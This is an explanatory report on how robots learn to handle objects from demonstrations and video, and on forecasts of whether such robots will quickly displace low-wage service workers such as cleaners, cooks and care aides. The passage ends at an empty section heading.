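# Will robots that learn to handle objects displace low-wage service workers quickly?

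## Low-wage service work and how robots learn to handle objects

Low-wage service work is paid, in-person work near the bottom of the wage scale, such as cleaning, food preparation, serving, hotel housekeeping, laundry and basic care. Much of it consists of handling objects that are never in exactly the same place twice, such as dirty plates, crumpled sheets and bags of rubbish. This long kept robots out of the work, because engineers had to program their movements step by step. In recent years, robotics companies and university laboratories have turned to learned manipulation, in which a model trained largely on recordings of people doing a task generates the robot's movements. These robots can fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. Whether they will displace many service workers within a few years depends on how well they work outside the laboratory, how much they cost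 compared with a worker who earns $15 to $18 an hour, and what employers do with them.

### The occupations

The table lists six American occupations in which physical tasks like these are a large part of the job. The figures are for May 2025 and come from *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey of employers by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Occupation | Jobs | Median hourly pay |
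|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4,305,810 | $17.21 |
| Fast food and counter workers | 3,854,050 | $15.00 |
| Janitors and cleaners | 2,209,760 | $17.71 |
| Restaurant cooks | 1,409,890 | $17.98 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 860,670 | $17.07 |
| Dishwashers | 477,450 | $16.73 |
| All occupations | 155,495,730 | $24.51 |

Together the six occupations account for 13.1 million jobs, or 8.4% of the total, and home health and personal care aides are the largest occupation in the country. Median pay in the six ranges from 61% to 73% of the median for all workers.

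The list omits some occupations that involve similar work, including waiters and waitresses (2.3 million jobs, $16.94 an hour with tips) and nursing assistants (1.4 million, $20.32). The survey also leaves out the self-employed and employees of private households, so it does not count a cleaner whom a family pays directly. The pay figures exclude benefits, so an hour of work can cost the employer more than the table shows.

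### From demonstration to movement

In the older approach to robotics, engineers design and tune separate modules for perception, planning and control. Hochedel and Lalonde (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, note that such a robot is easier to inspect and control, but that it usually does only the tasks its designers had in mind, and each new task takes a great deal of engineering. This is enough for an ordinary robot vacuum, which finds its way around a room and sucks up what it passes over but never has to pick up an object. A restaurant tray robot drives between the kitchen and the tables while people load and unload it. Both machines can save labour, but neither uses learned manipulation, so good sales of either would be weak evidence of whether a robot can clear a table.

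Learned manipulation starts from a demonstration, a recorded example of a person doing the task. One common way to make one is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. The operator uses controls to steer the robot's arms through a task such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the joint positions and camera images. Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) that these recordings have the advantage of closely matching what the robot's body can do, because the robot itself made the movements. The main drawback is expense, because every hour of data requires both a robot and a person. The operator also often cannot feel the object, which makes delicate work clumsy, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

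Recording people directly, without a robot, is cheaper. The French news site Le Fil Robotique, in *Vers un modèle généraliste de locomanipulation humanoïde* (2026), described a light wearable system that records video from the wearer's point of view and synchronized body and hand movements. Its developers collected 500 hours of people moving about and handling things, and used them to train a model that controls a humanoid robot. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi (2026) used 100,000 hours of object handling recorded without a robot in more than 1,700 settings, from homes to industrial sites. One person recording full-time would need about 48 years to produce that much. However, people and robots move differently, and recordings made without a robot cannot teach a model the quirks of a particular machine. Xiaomi therefore added a second stage of training on robot data, including over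 7,200 hours that it collected with robots in real homes.

The model learns from the recordings to predict what the person did next. At each moment it receives an observation *o* (the camera pictures and the positions of the robot's joints) and an instruction *ℓ*, and it assigns a probability to each movement *a* that could follow. Training adjusts the numbers in the model to make the movement the person actually made more probable. It does this by minimising the sum of −log π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) over all the recorded moments, where π stands for the model. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning. Nobody writes down a rule for folding a sleeve, so any such rule exists only in the model's adjusted numbers.

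Most current work uses a robot foundation model, one large model that has learned many tasks, often on many different robots. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot foundation model built on a model that has already learned from images and text. The roboticist Benjie Holson explained the reason for this in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*: before it is trained to make tea, such a model has already learned roughly what a teapot is and that one might fill it with water. The training then only has to connect that knowledge with movements.

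A model designed to produce text has to be adapted to produce movements. OpenVLA, an open-source model that Hochedel and Lalonde tested, represents each movement as seven numbers for the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper. It divides the range of each number into 256 steps and treats each step as a word, so it moves the arm by predicting the next seven words. Later designs predict the numbers directly, several moments ahead at a time, which is faster and smoother. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a VLA of this later kind from Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco. In their experiments, the model received pictures from three cameras, one mounted between two robot arms and one on each wrist, together with a written instruction such as "make me an espresso". It first produced a short text naming the next sub-task ("pick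 up the coffee cup") and then joint angles and gripper commands at a rate of 50 per second.

A language model can also control a robot's body without a VLA. In many humanoids, the VLA is the middle layer of the software, between a model that interprets the request and a controller that coordinates the whole body. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) left out that layer and had a general-purpose OpenAI model choose directly from a library of ready-made skills, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer.

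After the broad training, developers fine-tune the general model by training it further on data from one task or one robot. Amin and colleagues first trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and various robots, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the particular job they wanted, such as assembling a box. In Holson's account of a single task, a person teleoperates the robot through it hundreds of times.

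A robot that only copies human operators can at best match their performance, and its small errors compound. A slightly bad grip, for example, leaves a shirt in a position that no demonstration contains, which makes the robot's next prediction worse and takes it further from anything it has learned. A five-minute task at 50 commands a second takes 15,000 commands, so errors have many chances to build up. The usual remedy is practice through reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task, a person or program scores the attempt, and further training makes the more successful behaviour more likely.

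In Amin and colleagues' method, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A second model, the value function, learns from these marks to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. Suppose its estimate falls from 400 steps to 300 after the robot has taken 50 steps. The robot is 100 steps closer after taking only 50, so those movements have an *advantage* of +50. If the estimate had risen to 420, the advantage would have been −70. The main model then trains on both good and bad attempts, with each movement labelled "positive" or "negative" according to whether its advantage is above or below a threshold for the task. When the robot is put to use, the label is set to "positive", which steers it towards the movements that got the job done sooner.

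An operator can also take over during practice to correct a mistake. Any moment when a person must correct, restart or take over from the robot is called an intervention. Amin and colleagues treated all such corrections as good examples and judged them useful mainly for fixing large mistakes. Corrections do little to make the robot faster, because taking over disrupts the work and even expert operators are inconsistent. By the company's own measurements, the full method more than doubled successful completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks. Robots can also practise without human corrections. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), robots repaired their own failed attempts with the help of models trained on videos of people, and success across seven tasks rose from 40% to 81%.

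All this still takes many human hours, and a new task can require more demonstrations and practice. How often it does matters a lot for service work, because one employee may do dozens of different tasks in a shift.

### Displacement, and what "quickly" means

A robot may be able to do part of a job without displacing any workers. Economists use "exposure" to mean the share of a job's tasks, or of an area's jobs, that a technology could affect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* rank occupations against one another, and the bureau warns that they are neither forecasts of employment nor estimates of worker replacement. Most of the studies behind the categories concern language models, so a low ranking for a cleaning job would be poor evidence that robots won't affect it.

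Displacement is a fall in the labour used for a task because a machine does it. In occupations with high turnover, employers can usually reduce labour without layoffs by hiring fewer people. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Janitors and Building Cleaners*, the occupation had 2.45 million jobs in 2024, including the self-employed, and will have about 351,300 openings a year between 2024 and 2034, most of them to replace people who retire or move to other work. Employers could bring employment 10% below its trend in five years by making about 49,000 fewer hires each year, which would leave about one opening in seven unfilled. No janitor would have to lose a job, so the loss would fall on people looking for work and would not appear in layoff statistics.

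Machines can also displace workers from a task without changing total employment. If a machine makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and employers then need more people for the tasks the machine cannot do. This extra demand for labour is called the productivity effect, and it is one reason the number of robots is a poor guide to the number of jobs.

Displacement counts as "quick" here if robots cause employment in a large service occupation to fall at least 10% below its earlier trend within five years. These numbers don't come from a theory, and someone interested in a particular town or hotel chain might reasonably choose others, but some fixed threshold is needed to test whether a forecast of quick displacement was wrong.

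The definition compares employment with a trend because some of these occupations are growing. As Axios reported in *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026), the Bureau expects 847,300 additional home health and personal care aides between 2025 and 2035. Half of that growth would bring the occupation to roughly 4.7 million after five years, and a 10% shortfall would reduce that to about 4.3 million, almost exactly the current number. Robots could therefore meet this definition of quick displacement while the number of aides stayed the same. For janitors, the Bureau projects growth of only 2% over a decade, so a 10% shortfall would mean around 200,000 fewer employed than today.

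A fall of 10% relative to trend in five years is large by the standards of past and projected change. The Bureau expects the number of data entry keyers to fall by 26% by 2035 and the number of word processors and typists to fall by 34%, TechInformed reported. At a steady rate, that is about 14% and 19% in five years. A service occupation that crossed the 10% threshold would therefore be shrinking, relative to its trend, not much more slowly than jobs whose main task computers have largely taken over.

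The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The projections can therefore serve as the trend, but they are poor evidence against rapid displacement. The Bureau observes that technology has tended to change occupations gradually, and it acknowledges that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before.

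The words "because of robots" are the hardest part of the definition to check. A recession, a higher minimum wage or a touch-screen that takes orders could each push fast-food employment below its trend, and Axios noted that a sharp drop in immigration may already be slowing job growth overall. Attributing a shortfall to robots requires a comparison, for instance between workplaces that bought them and similar ones that did not. The official count by occupation would also be slow to show a sudden change in how restaurants staff their kitchens. Each edition combines survey answers from three years, with the oldest in the May 2025 figures dating from November 2022, so the full change could take a few years to appear.

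## Three views on how fast service jobs will be displaced

Few people who forecast progress in robotics give a figure for employment. They usually predict when a robot will be able to do something, such as run a household, and leave readers to infer the effect on jobs. Their views fall roughly into three groups. Some roboticists and company founders expect capable robots within a few years, because robot models keep improving as they train on more data. Others, including several roboticists with decades of experience, expect a much longer wait, because robots lack data and a sense of touch and because products tend to arrive many years after demonstrations. A third group expects useful robots but thinks they will mostly fill vacancies and change the work people do.

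### The case for fast displacement

Sergey Levine, a professor at UC Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave a median estimate of five years, or about 2030, for when a robot could run a house by itself as well as a human housekeeper. He made the estimate in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. He thought building such a robot would take no profoundly new ideas, although researchers would have to combine known ones in the right way and would need a bit of luck.

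Levine expects progress to speed up once robots start doing work that customers want. A working robot records its successes and mistakes. The company can train its model on those recordings and copy the improved model to all its robots, which can then take on more jobs and produce more recordings. Levine calls this a flywheel, and in 2025 he hoped the first robot able to start it was only one or two years away. Many of the mistakes would do little harm, since a robot can refold a T-shirt, whereas a driverless car's mistake may injure someone.

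Patel objected that baristas and waiters rarely stand in one place repeating one task. They also restock, fix machines and walk between the counter and the till, and a robot might need thousands of demonstrations to learn each of these activities. Levine replied that a model with enough varied experience begins to combine skills by itself. One of his company's laundry robots picked up two T-shirts by accident, started folding one, and threw the other back into the bin when it got in the way. Nobody had planned to teach it that. But this is a small example, far short of a robot learning to wait tables.

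The best quantitative support for the fast view comes from Generalist, a start-up in San Mateo, California. For Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, the company trained models on different amounts of data and then fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks. It measured how far the movements each model predicted were from the correct ones. The error *L* followed a power law:

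*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^α

Here *D* is the number of recorded movement sequences in the broad training, and *D*c and α are constants that the company fitted to its measurements. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−α. Progress that follows a power law is therefore predictable, but it may require a very large amount of data. If α were 0.5, four times as much data would halve the error, but if α were 0.1, halving it would take about 1,000 times as much.

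A smaller prediction error also does not guarantee that the robot finishes the job. In Generalist's blind comparisons on real robots, success rates rose as the amount of broad training increased. The highest rates, up to 99% in some cases, also required more than 550 hours of recordings of the specific tasks. One person working full-time would need about 14 weeks to record that much.

By August 2026 the company had greatly reduced the need for such recordings, at least for simple tasks. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that attempted ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. It succeeded 59% of the time after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of demonstrations. The company called the success rates modest but wrote of the gains from more training,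 "We do not yet see where that curve asymptotes." If the gains continue, teaching a robot the dozens of small tasks in a cleaner's shift could become a minor expense.

Hardware is getting cheaper too. Levine told Patel that the research robot he used in 2014 cost $400,000, that he later bought arms for $30,000 each, and that Physical Intelligence now pays about $3,000 per arm. The 2014 robot had two arms and a mobile base, so the tenfold fall in the price of a single arm is the fairer comparison. Better software contributes because a robot that can watch and correct its own hand doesn't need such precise motors.

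Robots also benefit from progress in the rest of AI. Physical Intelligence built its model on Gemma, a language model Google had released openly. Théophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that he expects general AI companies to solve long-range planning, which would leave robotics companies with tasks of five to ten minutes. A more ambitious argument is that AI systems able to do research will speed up robotics itself. That seems plausible for designing models and writing training code, but less so for problems that only show up after long physical use. Agility Robotics, for example, discovered a fault in its robots' legs only after thousands of steps had bent a circuit board enough for a cable to come loose.

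Company founders have made bolder forecasts than Levine. The news site OODA Loop reported that Brett Adcock, chief executive of Figure, predicted humanoids would work unsupervised for days in unfamiliar homes in 2026. 1X, another humanoid company, aims to put its robots in homes by the end of 2026, although its testing programme excludes families with young children. Around the start of September, Understanding AI still expected such deployments to be quite limited and some to rely heavily on teleoperation.

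RethinkX, a think tank where Adam Dorr directs research, makes the most explicit prediction about jobs. It regards hands-on work such as cooking and dishwashing as exactly what humanoids are built to do. In *How can we prepare society for the disruption by humanoid robots?* (2026), RethinkX advises protecting people instead of jobs, because the jobs "cannot be saved". Levine is much more cautious. When Patel suggested that a robot able to run a house could do most blue-collar work, Levine declined to estimate the share of physical labour that robots would do in five years. He expected a person and a robot together to do better than either alone.

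Several of these people have a lot of money at stake. Levine co-founded the company whose progress he was describing. Generalist raised $400 million at a valuation of $2 billion in June 2026, according to Sacra's *Generalist*. Figure has raised nearly $2 billion and is valued at $39 billion, according to Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*. Their forecasts help them raise money, so Generalist's measurements deserve more weight than a founder's promise about next year, even though the company did the measuring itself.

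### The case for slow displacement

Ken Goldberg, also a roboticist at UC Berkeley, agrees that models trained on data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts that this will happen soon. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial in Science Robotics, Goldberg (2025) writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A robot model needs video matched with the robot's own movement commands, and the largest such dataset reported at the time held about one year of video. Companies had collected it in slightly under a year, so at that rate they would need about 100,000 years to collect as much data for robots as the vision-language model has.

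Goldberg sees problems with using simulation or online video as a shortcut. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that are very hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. All the video on YouTube, about 35,000 years of it, would fill only about a third of the gap. Much of it shows nobody handling anything, and researchers cannot yet recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional video.

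The 100,000-year figure illustrates the shortage well but is a poor basis for a forecast, because companies are collecting data much faster than before. Three months after the editorial, Generalist reported that it had 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, reaching 100,000 years would still take about 1,700 years. It would take about 11 years if the pace doubled every year, and just over four if it rose tenfold every year. Some of the company's recordings come from people using hand-held grippers, so Goldberg might not count all of them as robot data. He repeated his argument after Generalist's announcement in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, an interview with Euchner published in January 2026.

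Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models do. Levine said his company's dataset was 10 to 100 times smaller than those used for models of text and images, a far narrower gap than Goldberg's. The companies also disagree. Generalist presented its figures under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", while Adcock called data the main constraint and planned to spend at least $100 million on it in 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026).

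Goldberg's remedy resembles Levine's flywheel. He wants companies to combine learned models with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to sell for narrow jobs and can collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. A fleet of 100,000 robots working eight hours a day would collect 100,000 years of data in three years. The data gap could therefore close quickly with a very large fleet, but companies would first have to build robots good enough to sell in such numbers. Data from sorting packages may also do little to help a robot learn to clean a hotel bathroom.

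Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks most companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong kind of data. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match human manual workers at lower cost within decades.

Brooks starts with three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In all three, engineers prepared the data to suit human senses or human language. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering that preserve what a listener needs. Image systems borrow part of their structure from animals' visual systems, and language models work with pieces of written words. People have no comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying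 touch, so Brooks doubts that a robot can learn dexterity from video, which doesn't capture touch.

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long to light it. She can still feel with the rest of her hand, however. The films suggest that a robot without touch might be slow at such work, which would matter a great deal to an employer comparing hourly costs, but they do not show that the robot could not do it.

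Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing when they learn only which movement to make next. People seem to follow a plan, such as getting a match out of the box and then turning it round, and use touch to adjust the plan as they go. He believes robots would have to learn both to plan and to adjust.

The main evidence against the touch argument comes from Benjie Holson, who had shared Brooks's doubts. Holson expected that a robot would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. A camera on the wrist can see the rubber fingertips bend or the bread flatten under the knife, and the model can infer the force from that. Holson told Scientific American that this works "way better than I expected". The result weakens the claim that video leaves out something essential, at least for tasks where the effects of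 force are visible. Helping a frail person out of bed is a harder case, because the robot would have to judge how much of the person's weight it was carrying.

Many service tasks need much less dexterity than lighting a match. Holson estimates that robots trained on demonstrations place their hands to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is precise enough for folding towels. Brooks (2026) predicted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the dexterity of robots in use will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he added that it may improve markedly before then. Even if he is right, robots could take over much of the work in hotel laundries. Brooks also expects plenty of useful robots with wheels and simple grippers, so his scepticism about humanoids does not rule out displacement by other machines.

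The slow view also rests on the time it takes to turn a working demonstration into a product, which by Brooks's rule of thumb is more than ten years. In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he added that even software typically needs 20 years or more to spread widely, and that technologies which reshaped the world economy took over 50. The 50-year figure is not a good guide to how long a 10% fall in the number of hotel cleaners would take, because that would be a much smaller change. The ten-year rule is more relevant, because the most impressive demonstrations of learned manipulation are only one or two years old.

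The sceptics have interests of their own. Goldberg's company uses the mixture of methods he recommends. Brooks's company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why they should fund such robots if humanoids will soon do most jobs. Holson worked closely with Brooks at Robust.AI in 2025 and had moved to OpenAI by September 2026.

### Robots in place of missing workers

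In countries with ageing populations, more people need help while the number of workers stagnates or falls, so robots could do a great deal of service work without putting anyone out of a job. Japan Airlines is using humanoids for baggage handling and cabin cleaning at Tokyo's Haneda Airport because of a labour shortage, the newsletter Superhuman reported. Economists have found some support for this view in nursing homes that bought robots.

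People on both sides of the argument about speed point to a shortage of workers. Adcock told New Atlas that the near-term problem is a labour shortage and that he did not expect robots to take people's jobs "at mass scale", although he thinks physical work will probably become optional in the long run. Goldberg's editorial begins with the need to support an ageing population that has too few workers. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) warned that most people now aged 40 to 65 will have no care workers to look after them at the end of their lives. He does not expect robots to fill that gap in time, because nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated a robot doing even one task such as helping someone wash or use the toilet.

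RethinkX's *What will happen to all the jobs* (2026) replies that robots start with tasks that are dangerous, dull or hard to staff, which gives the false impression that they only improve existing jobs. As robots get better, it argues, they take more of the tasks that people had kept. If this is right, good results from the first few years would not show that later workers were safe.

Amazon is an example of a growing company that might need fewer people. The New York Times described internal documents showing that Amazon was on track to replace about 600,000 jobs with robots, even though it expected sales to double by 2033. The Week's *The robot revolution* quotes Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who studies automation, as saying that once Amazon can do this profitably, "it will spread to others too". Amazon's warehouses are easier for robots than hotels or restaurants because the company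 can design the buildings around the machines.

A vacancy also does not always mean that workers are missing. Most openings for janitors, for example, come from ordinary turnover, and a robot that filled one would displace whoever would have been hired. Even where employers struggle to hire, some could find a cleaner by offering $20 an hour instead of $17, so a robot might prevent a pay rise without taking anyone's job. The case for robots as a substitute for missing workers is strongest where the work would otherwise go undone, as in much of elder care, but current robots are least capable of that work.

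### Forecasts with dates

| Forecaster | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Adcock (OODA Loop) | Humanoids work unsupervised for days in unfamiliar homes | 2026 |
| Levine (Patel) | A robot runs a household by itself | About 2030 (median) |
| Holson (Scientific American) | Home robots | 2032 or later |
| Brooks (Brooks) | An expensive robot can get around almost any US home | 2030 or later |
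| Brooks (Brooks) | An affordable robot can do the same | 2035 or later |
| Brooks (Brooks) | Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 |

Holson's forecast is the clearest case of someone changing their mind. In September 2025, he argued in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that folding laundry happened to suit existing methods and that general-purpose robots would require new ones. At the time, he thought home robots were at least 15 years away. After Physical Intelligence completed most of his test tasks within months, he shortened that to at least six years. He had expected a much longer wait for even a demonstration of a robot doing something useful in a home. He still expects that turning demonstrations into products will be slow.

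The forecasters disagree more than their dates suggest. Holson considers 2032 the earliest likely date, whereas Levine gives 2030 as a midpoint, with even odds that it will take longer. Brooks made the predictions in the table in 2018, and he now thinks his two dates for home robots may be too early. He says his 2018 predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic, but in many of them he predicted only that something would not happen before a certain year, which is easier to get right than when it will happen. These are also the opinions of a few prominent people, and a survey of roboticists might produce different results.

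None of the forecasts in the table is about employment. If Levine's median is right, employers would have only a year or two to buy and install household-capable robots before the end of 2031. That would leave little time for employment in a large occupation to fall 10% below its trend. But running a household is harder than folding sheets in a hotel laundry all day, so robots that do only the easier work could arrive sooner.

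### Where the views part

- Levine and Generalist expect that varied data will let robots use their skills on new objects and in new rooms. Goldberg and Brooks think that current data will not get them there soon.
- A robot that works well in a video may still need frequent help during a full shift. The fast view depends on practice at work making that help rare.
- Arms have become much cheaper, but an employer also pays for the rest of the robot, its installation, repairs and supervision. The total has to compete with a worker who earns $15 to $18 an hour.
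- Brooks considers today's walking humanoids unsafe near people, while 1X is betting on a lighter design. Safety rules, liability and import limits could delay even robots that do the work well.
- RethinkX expects robots to take over jobs one task at a time. People who expect jobs to change instead think that enough tasks will remain to keep workers employed.
- Industrial robots have been in factories for decades. Their effects on employment and wages are a test of whether growth elsewhere makes up for the work that machines take.
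- Some service workplaces already use robots, and what happened to their staff bears directly on whether robots fill vacancies or reduce hiring.
- The head of one humanoid company has predicted robots in 10% of US households by 2030. Brooks replies that no technology has ever spread anywhere near that fast.

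## Whether skills learned from demonstrations and video carry over to new places

A robot that learned to clean in one building will encounter higher shelves, dimmer light and thicker towels in the next. Roboticists call the ability to cope with such changes generalisation. Levine expects varied training data to produce it, while Goldberg and Brooks doubt that current data will do so soon. The evidence is easy to misread because developers use the word for at least four abilities: working in a new place, handling a new object, doing a new task and controlling a new robot. Success at one is only weak evidence of success at the others.

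### Three kinds of recording

Teleoperation gives the most exact record, but someone has to bring a robot and an operator to each new kitchen in the training data. The recorded demonstrations also tend to be slow, which Generalist attributes to the delay in the controls and to operators who can't feel the object or see it well.

People who wear recording devices can work at their normal speed where they already are. Generalist's equipment includes hand-held grippers, so these recordings show the movements of a gripper rather than those of human hands. By April 2026, the company had over half a million hours of recordings, nearly twice as many as five months earlier.

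Ordinary video of people is the cheapest and most varied source of training data, but it doesn't record force or the exact position of the fingers. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to work around this. Some researchers use video only to teach a model what objects and scenes look like. Others estimate how the person's hand moved and train the robot model on that movement, or track individual points across the image.

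Even a perfect recording of a person's hand movements would have to be converted into movements a robot can make. All the robot arms in Ai and colleagues' experiments end in two parallel jaws. To turn a video of someone folding a towel into training data for such an arm, software has to locate the hand in three dimensions, convert the pinch of thumb and finger into a jaw opening, and work out how the arm can reach the same spot. Some hand movements have no equivalent. A person can turn a washer between their fingertips, but a robot with simple jaws may have to put it down and pick it up again, or use its other arm. The robot's cameras also show metal arms where the video showed skin and sleeves.

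In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (December 2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence trained models on both robot data and video of people. The video helped only after a model had trained on robot data from enough different scenes, tasks and robots. For those models, adding the video nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the video. The researchers think that varied training leads a model to represent a hand and a gripper in similar ways.

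In that study, video of people supplemented robot data but did not replace it. Generalist, however, used no robot data in the broad training of its GEN-1 model. The most likely reason for the difference is that Generalist's wearable devices record much of what ordinary video leaves out.

### Learning from clumsy work

Any large collection of recordings includes some clumsy work. A model trained on ten ways of folding a shirt, some of them bad, may learn a poor average of all ten. Developers therefore often discard the worse recordings, which also removes some variety.

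For π0.7, Physical Intelligence's April 2026 model, Ai and colleagues kept the recordings of poor attempts and labelled them. Each label could give the attempt's length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. The model learned how movements differ between good and bad attempts. When running the model, the researchers always asked for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about 15% of the task's recordings had matched.

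Researchers tested the method on laundry folding by training eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their recordings, with and without labels. Adding worse recordings could reduce performance without labels, but with labels, performance kept improving as the collection grew, even though its average quality fell.

The instruction can also include a picture of the goal. A separate image-generating model draws what the robot's cameras should see at the end of the current step, such as an open fridge, and redraws it at least every four seconds. This model has learned from a vast number of web pictures, so it can supply knowledge the robot data lacks. For example, the company had recorded robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but not the reverse. When the researchers asked for the reverse, the robot needed the goal pictures to succeed.

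Ai and colleagues also tested whether variety in the data matters. They trained one model without the most varied 20% of their robot data and another without a random 20%. The model that lacked the varied recordings did much worse on simple tasks for which the company had collected no data. This is some of the best evidence for Levine's position (he is one of the paper's authors), because both models had the same amount of data, which separates the effect of variety from that of quantity.

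### New tasks and new objects

Generalist fine-tuned each model on three tasks to measure how much broad training helps a robot learn a new task. GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data per task.

| Task | No broad training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average success | 19% | 64% | 99% |

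The rise from 19% to 64% better isolates the effect of broad training, because it compares versions of GEN-0 with and without it. The rise to 99% has several causes, because GEN-1 had more data than GEN-0 but also practised by reinforcement learning and used better methods for running the model. The company says some other tasks did not reach 99%, so the table shows some of its best results. GEN-1 had to learn both the task and the robot's body from that single hour of data. However, Generalist gave no success rate for a robot that learned a task in one building and then did it in another.

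GEN-1.5 succeeded at short tasks 59% of the time after a single demonstration, without any further training. According to Generalist, the model's memory holds 30 seconds of images and movements. An operator fills part of it with the demonstration, and the model then tries to do the same thing with the objects in front of it. The demonstration can come from hand-held grippers, the robot itself or a simulator, and in some cases a person only had to do the task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras.

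Operators can also chain demonstrations. Given one recording of someone unzipping a pencil pouch and another of someone taking money out of it, the robot did both in a row and worked out the movements in between. Chaining matters because a demonstration of making a bed would not fit into 30 seconds. Generalist describes skills learned this way as more brittle than those learned through fine-tuning.

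The same model handled some objects that were missing from its demonstrations. After five minutes of recordings of people twisting the lid off a jar, it could open cups and bottles it had never seen. Similar training taught it to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. It then swept with a banana instead, and when given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. A search through nearly 1.9 million recorded scenes found nothing closely resembling this use of the dustpan. These examples suggest considerable flexibility, but Generalist published no success rates for them.

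In *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence tested its model on a longer task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. When told only to do this, the robot made several false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then trained a second model on the instructions from several such sessions, and the robot did about as well when that model gave the steps instead of the coach. Nobody had to teleoperate the robot through the task. If this works more widely, a kitchen supervisor could teach a robot without any special equipment.

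After a long search, the company found that the model's training data included two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, and some related recordings from a public dataset. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data they cannot be sure which tasks are new, and that the model may be recombining things it has already learned. They argue that this makes little practical difference. Their argument is reasonable for kitchen appliances, which mostly involve opening, closing, lifting and tipping. It is weaker for care work, because recombining learned skills will not help a robot support a frail person if nothing in its training resembles that.

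Robots still do better on familiar tasks. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, compared with 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. A robot that succeeds at 70% of unfamiliar tasks would complete five in a row only about 17% of the time, assuming that a failure in one did not affect the others.

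### New robots

The most precise result for π0.7 comes from a test on a new robot. Physical Intelligence had recorded people operating a pair of small, light robot arms to fold shirts. It then had the model fold shirts with two much larger and heavier industrial arms, for which the company had no laundry data. For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, tried the same task.

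The model succeeded 80% of the time and the operators 80.6%, though the operators got slightly further through the task on average (90.9% compared with 85.6%). The model also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms better. People operating the small arms had often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table.

The operators were using an awkward machine for the first time and would presumably have improved with practice, so the result does not mean that the robot folded shirts as well as a laundry worker. It matters mainly for cost, since a company that can reuse its recordings does not have to start again with each new robot.

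Google DeepMind's recent announcements are also mostly about adapting to or controlling different robots. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a small model that can adapt to a new robot with a few hours of data. In November it announced its most advanced VLA, which, according to the company's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, can control robots of any shape or size, from tabletop arms to full humanoids. A model that can control many kinds of robots could be used in more workplaces, but it might still fail when a robot enters an unfamiliar room.

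### New places

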